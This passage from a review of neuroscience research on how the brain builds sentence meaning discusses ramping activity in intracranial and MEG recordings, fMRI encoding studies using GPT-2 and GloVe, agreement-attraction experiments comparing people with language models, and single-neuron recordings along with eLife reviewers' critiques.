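Patients may pay more attention to text that makes sense, and their accuracy on the memory task gives some idea of this. In the study by Woolnough and colleagues, patients picked the right word after 97% of sentences, 93% of word lists, 90% of jabberwocky sentences and 86% of pseudoword lists. If ramping reflected effort, it should have been steepest for the pseudoword lists, which were the hardest. Fedorenko and colleagues also ruled out lapses of attention as the reason activity didn't ramp in conditions other than real sentences, since it didn't ramp there even in trials that patients answered correctly.

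The nonword lists also control for the simplest kind of memory load. Patients had to remember eight items in every condition, so storing a growing number of separate items can't by itself explain a rise that occurs only in sentences. Memory for a growing structure could still explain it, but that is what Desbordes and colleagues mean by maintaining, so this explanation supports their hypothesis. The lists also had the same pace and number of items as the sentences, so effects of elapsed time, such as fatigue or waiting for the question, should have been the same in both.

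Words late in a sentence are easier to predict, which could also affect activity. However, easier words should evoke less activity, as in the second group of electrodes that Woolnough and colleagues found. Actively predicting what comes next might still raise activity, but Fedorenko and colleagues point out that activity did not fall once a clause was complete and the reader had no grammatical need for another word.

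A more serious problem for the decoding analysis is that a patient's brain might register more firmly with each pseudoword that the sentence is nonsense. The gap between the conditions would then widen and decoding accuracy would rise over the sentence, even without any composition in the normal sentences. We can't rule this out with the language models. After three pseudowords, a fourth is likely, so a network trained to predict text does better if it registers that the text is nonsense.

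High-gamma recordings partly address this objection, because activity rises in the normal sentences and not in the nonsense. The timing makes it less plausible that this rise reflects growing certainty that the sentence is normal. Readers can recognize jabberwocky by the second word ("The gar"), so certainty should level off early, but activity in normal sentences kept growing up to the eighth word. None of these studies measured readers' certainty, though. A direct test would use sentences that turn into jabberwocky halfway, to see whether the signal stops growing at once or only after several pseudowords.

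None of the controls rules out an effect of related words. "School", "late" and "overslept" are related, and thinking of one may prolong the brain's response to the next. Fedorenko and colleagues scrambled words across sentences, which destroys these associations along with the grammar. They suggest trying lists such as "cat, dog, pig", whose members are related, and "cookie, girl, eat", which a reader could combine into a meaning without grammar. If the first kind of list produced a full ramp, association would be enough to explain it.

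### Progress through the sentence

The experiments with eight-word strings could not separate elapsed time from progress through the sentence, because the fourth word always came at the same time and marked the halfway point. Comparing sentences with word lists rules out a process that tracks time regardless of content, but a process that starts only in sentences could still depend on elapsed time. *Neural ramping dynamics scale with relative progress in sentences, not elapsed time* (Zeine, Donhauser and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by analysing MEG recordings of 71 people who listened to natural Dutch sentences and word lists.

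The ramping in the recordings was better explained by relative progress through the sentence than by elapsed time. If relative progress sets the signal, then three seconds into a six-second sentence it should be at the level it reaches halfway through a three-second sentence. If elapsed time sets it, it should instead match the level at the end of the three-second sentence. The main sustained signal rose through the sentence, was absent in word lists, and reached a similar maximum however long the sentence was. It depended mainly on relative position, and less on the words themselves or on boundaries in the intonation.

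The rise was logarithmic, so it was steep at first and then levelled off. One curve of this shape is

signal = log₁₀(1 + 9*p*)

where *p* is the fraction of the sentence already heard. The signal runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 0.51 a quarter of the way through and 0.74 at the halfway point.

These results count against the idea that the ramp measures certainty that the sentence is normal, because certainty should depend on how many words a person has heard, not on how many are left. They also cast doubt on the reasoning behind Dehaene's prediction, because if every word added its own share of activity, long sentences would end with more activity than short ones. However, his slides summarise the recordings of Nelson and colleagues, who used sentences of three to seven words, as a steady increase with sentence length. Both results may be right, because MEG and high-gamma power measure different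 things, and listening to natural speech differs from reading short sentences word by word. Messi et al. (2026) ask whether the rise extends from sentences to stories.

It is also unclear how the brain could track relative progress, since a listener doesn't know in advance how long a sentence will be. Grammar provides some clues. After "The friend of Bill will", for example, at least a verb has to follow. A brain that tracked how much the grammar still required could produce a signal that peaks near the end of both short and long sentences. But many sentences could end at a given word or continue for ten more, and in those the listener would have to guess.

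## Three other studies: brain scans, grammatical violations and single neurons

In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) removed information from what language models learned, so the 51 people in their fMRI study could listen to an ordinary story, an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. When researchers remove the meaning from what people read, as in Jabberwocky, people may stop trying to understand it.

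### Models trained without grammar or without meaning

The team made two reduced versions of a large collection of novels. One kept only the content words, so "The boy kissed the girls" would become "boy kissed girls". The other replaced each word with its grammatical description, roughly "article, singular noun, past-tense verb, article, plural noun", along with the number of phrases that end at that word. The team trained two models, GloVe and GPT-2, on each version and on the full text. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while the vector from GPT-2, a transformer, also depends on the words before it.

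The separation was good but not perfect. Classifiers could identify a word's grammatical category more than 95% of the time from the vectors of models trained on grammar alone. With models trained on content words, their accuracy was still 45%, compared with 16% for guessing. Content words carry some grammatical information, since "girls" is plural with or without "the".

Encoding models then used the vectors to predict activity in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, after allowing for loudness, word onsets and word frequency. Both kinds of vector improved the predictions across a wide network in both hemispheres, so the brain doesn't divide neatly into grammar areas and meaning areas. Grammar vectors did best in the upper and front parts of the temporal lobe and in parts of the inferior frontal gyrus, while meaning vectors did best further back, in the posterior middle temporal gyrus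 and the angular gyrus. Of the voxels in the top 10% for either kind of GPT-2 vector, 20% in the left hemisphere and 60% in the right were in the top 10% for both.

GPT-2 trained on the full text predicted brain activity better than the two reduced sets of vectors combined, and GloVe showed no such gain. This could reflect semantic composition, because only GPT-2 can use grammar to relate one word to another. But the gain could also come from information about meaning that neither reduced model had, since the content-word version drops "and" and "or", as Pasquiou and colleagues note.

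The team also varied how many preceding words GPT-2 could use, counting punctuation marks as words. Giving it five words of context improved predictions over GloVe, which uses no context, in 1.6 times as many voxels in the left hemisphere as in the right. Increasing the context from 15 to 45 words improved predictions in 2.8 times as many voxels in the right hemisphere as in the left. The story's sentences averaged about 15 words, so the right hemisphere seems to be more involved in connecting one sentence with another. The team could only partly control for the pauses and stress that listeners hear, which correlate with grammar.

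### Same words, different meaning

The words in a story vary so much that a model can predict a good deal of brain activity from word content alone. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, made this harder by writing 108 sentences in six sets, with most words shared within each set. One set starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Swapping the cameraman and the director changes the meaning but keeps every word.

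Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two representations were, then correlated the two lists of similarities. Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain. The 918 pairs within the sets gave a different picture in the brain's language regions:

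| Model | What it represents | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | Words, without their order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (mean of five) | Words in context | −0.045 |
| Graph | Explicit links between words | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | A separate vector for each role | 0.070 |

The hybrid model resembles the scheme in Dehaene's lecture, in which the brain binds each word to its role. It did significantly better than the transformers, although its correlation of 0.070 is still weak.

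People's own ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning had almost no correlation with the brain data. This is a problem for the study, because if the scans had captured sentence meaning well, human judgements should have matched them at least as closely as a hand-built model did. A reviewer of *When word order matters* raised this point and worried that averaging five transformers might hide differences between them. The worry about averaging seems misplaced, since Fodor and colleagues averaged the correlations, not the representations. Another reviewer noted that the study did not fully control which words appeared in each condition. The journal, eLife, rated the evidence "solid" overall.

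These results are compatible with those of Pasquiou and colleagues. GPT-2 may predict brain activity during a story largely because it represents the words well, but still process "who did what to whom" differently from the brain.

### Expecting a word or expecting a structure

A language model could get much of grammar right just by learning which words tend to appear next to each other. In *Disentangling Hierarchical and Sequential Computations during Sentence Processing*, Zacharopoulos, Dehaene and Lakretz (2022) asked whether people also rely on this. They adapted a test in which people listen to runs of five tones. A different tone after four identical ones is surprising at that moment, but if nearly every run ends that way, five identical tones break the larger pattern. Earlier studies suggested that the brain tracks both kinds of regularity in sounds.

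Agreement can separate them in sentences. In "The pilot who knows the doctors smiles," the verb correctly agrees with "pilot", but "doctors smiles" is an unlikely pair of neighbours. Changing the number of "doctor" and of the verb gives four versions:

| Sentence | Neighbouring words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot who knows the doctor smiles | Fit | Correct |
| The pilot who knows the doctors smiles | Clash | Correct |
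| The pilot who knows the doctors smile | Fit | Violation |
| The pilot who knows the doctor smile | Clash | Violation |

The language models reacted to both kinds of violation, whereas people's MEG responses showed only the effect of structure. In a simple sentence such as "The pilot smiles", the subject is next to its verb and both strategies give the same answer, so a model can match people on a lot of ordinary text without processing it the same way.

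MEG can miss weak or scattered activity, so the missing response doesn't prove that people ignore neighbouring words. A later behavioural experiment suggests they don't ignore them entirely. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement in humans*, analysed 34 English speakers' grammar judgements on sentences of this form. The speakers made significantly more errors when the two nouns differed in number, but only if the distracting noun came directly before the verb. Two transformers performed close to chance in that position, while people still judged most sentences correctly.

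One explanation is that people do calculate how likely one word is to follow another. The researchers also consider that a reader who reaches the verb may search memory for its subject and sometimes retrieve a recent noun by mistake. That would make the behaviour compatible with the MEG result. Simulations in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* point to the same difference between models and people. Nouns closer to the verb in word order misled the models more, while people made more errors with nouns closer to the verb in the sentence's structure. One of the two transformers in the behavioural experiment had 1.3 billion parameters. Current models have far more and may not share the weakness.

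### Recording from single neurons

An fMRI voxel or a MEG sensor averages over a huge number of cells, so neither would reveal a group as small as the two number units in Lakretz's first network. Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, cite those network results as a reason to record from individual neurons. They also used only grammatical sentences, warning that an ungrammatical one may trigger extra activity that masks the finer signals of normal comprehension.

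The team recorded from 21 epilepsy patients at the University of California, Los Angeles. They recorded more than 1,000 neurons through microwires, along with signals from over 1,500 ordinary electrode contacts. The patients read 152 sentences of two to five words three times and heard them three times. During reading, a new word appeared every half second. Many of the sentences differed in a single feature. For example, "He smiles" differs from "They smile" in number and from "He smiled" in tense. To keep the patients' attention on the meaning, the team had them press a button whenever a word had to do with food.

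### A model of each neuron

For each neuron, the researchers fitted one encoding model for reading and another for listening. They chose the features themselves: letters or speech sounds, word frequency, position in the sentence, meaning and grammar. So although artificial networks helped motivate the search, the study did not map a language model's activation vectors onto neurons.

A neuron may respond some time after a word appears, so each feature has a separate weight for each delay:

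predicted firing at time *t* = Σ *w*(*f*, *d*) × *f*(*t* − *d*)

The sum runs over every feature *f* and every delay *d*. Suppose one feature is 1 at the moment a word containing "w" appears and 0 otherwise. If its weight is 8 at a delay of 200 milliseconds and zero at other delays, the model predicts 8 extra spikes per second, 200 milliseconds after each such word appears. The real models had 92 features for reading and 94 for listening. Each model's score was the correlation between predicted and actual firing on data not used to fit the model.

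To find out which information mattered, they removed a group of features, refitted the model and measured how far the score fell. In a hypothetical example, a neuron's score is 0.40 with the full model, 0.15 without letters and 0.39 without grammar. Removing letters lowers the score by 0.25 and removing grammar by 0.01, so the neuron appears to respond to letters.

Lakretz and colleagues describe this as estimating a feature's causal role, which is too strong. Removing a feature from a regression changes only the researchers' prediction, whereas removing a unit from a network changes the network itself. The method can also underestimate the importance of information that several features share. For example, many plural nouns end in "s", so a regression without the grammatical number feature could recover some of that information from the letters.

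### Letters, sounds and cells that respond to both

One neuron in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, fired about 170 milliseconds after each written word but barely fired when the patient heard the same sentences. Neurons in the superior temporal gyrus, along the top of the temporal lobe, responded to speech rather than writing. One began firing about 50 milliseconds after speech started and hardly fired during reading.

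Some of these cells responded to much smaller details. A neuron in the right fusiform gyrus fired for "k", "v", "y" and "z", letters that contain a V shape. One in the left fusiform gyrus responded to "w" in the middle or at the end of a word, as in "flowers", but not at the beginning, as in "will". In the auditory areas, one neuron responded most strongly to the "sh" sound in "she" and a similar consonant, and another responded most strongly to the vowel sound in "boy".

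The ordinary contacts mostly did not pick up this detail. Firing in these regions correlated with high-gamma power from the same microwire, but much less with high-gamma power from the nearest ordinary contact, which the researchers say was 2–3 millimetres away. High-gamma power at such contacts was the main evidence that activity ramps up through a sentence. It can show that a patch of cortex becomes more active, but these recordings suggest that it reveals little about what individual cells there are doing.

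Further along the language network, in the middle temporal and inferior frontal gyri, the team found neurons that responded to both written and spoken sentences, which it calls amodal. One in the middle temporal gyrus fired slightly more for questions than for statements, both when read and when heard. For most of the amodal neurons, several groups of features improved the prediction of their activity.

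No neuron was strongly selective for a single grammatical feature such as number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the brain may spread grammar over many neurons with overlapping roles, as transformers seem to do, and use more specialised cells for letters and sounds. *Tree-Like Neural Codes for Syntax in the Human Brain*, which used an artificial network to predict intracranial recordings, provides some support for this. Responses 0.8 to 1.2 seconds after the end of a word matched components of the network that jointly represented the sentence's tree of phrases.

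However, the study could easily have missed specialised grammar cells. If they were as rare as the number units in the network, two in 1,300, a random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain one or two. The sample wasn't random either, because doctors had placed most of the microwires in the medial temporal lobe, which is better known for memory than for grammar. The sentences were also too short to put much between a subject and its verb, and one like "They smile" requires no long-distance storage.

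### "Incomplete" evidence

eLife publishes papers together with their reviews and a short editorial assessment. It called the recordings "a valuable resource" but judged the evidence for the central claims "incomplete". The editors wanted to know how many neurons showed each effect, whether the amodal cells encoded the same thing in reading and listening, and whether other explanations could account for the results.

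The first of the three reviewers complained that the paper mostly describes a few "hand-picked" neurons and makes little use of its carefully matched sentences, and also doubted that all the electrodes were where the paper places them. The third pointed out that with so many neurons and features, some cells will look selective by chance, and that the study doesn't appear to correct for this across neurons. For example, if the test wrongly passed one unselective neuron in twenty, about 50 out of 1,000 such neurons would look selective, far more than the paper describes in detail.

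The split between reading and listening is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper shows the raw activity of 33 neurons from auditory areas that all strongly prefer speech, and of several from the fusiform gyrus that prefer written words. The claims about particular letters are less certain. The experiment contained only 508 words, and words that begin with "w" are often short and common, like "why", so a neuron that seems to ignore "w" at the start of a word might be ignoring short, common words instead. The reviewers also asked whether the cells respond to language at all or just to shapes and sounds, since a V shape is a visual pattern as well as part of a letter.

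Calling a neuron "amodal" also requires a stricter test. A neuron that fired whenever the patient paid attention would respond to both speech and text without representing anything about language. Lakretz and colleagues accepted all the recommendations, and plan to fit each neuron's model on listening data and test it on reading data, or the reverse. Accurate predictions would show that the neuron's response to the features shared by speech and text carries over from one to the other. They also promised to report the proportion of significant neurons in each region, correct for multiple comparisons, and control for the loudness of speech and the visual properties of text.

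The team also plans to study grammatical number directly by comparing responses to the sound "s" when it marks a plural ("cats"), when it marks a verb ("sits") and when it is just part of a word ("pass"). A neuron that responded only to the plural "s" would be much better evidence for a grammatical code than the slight preference for questions.
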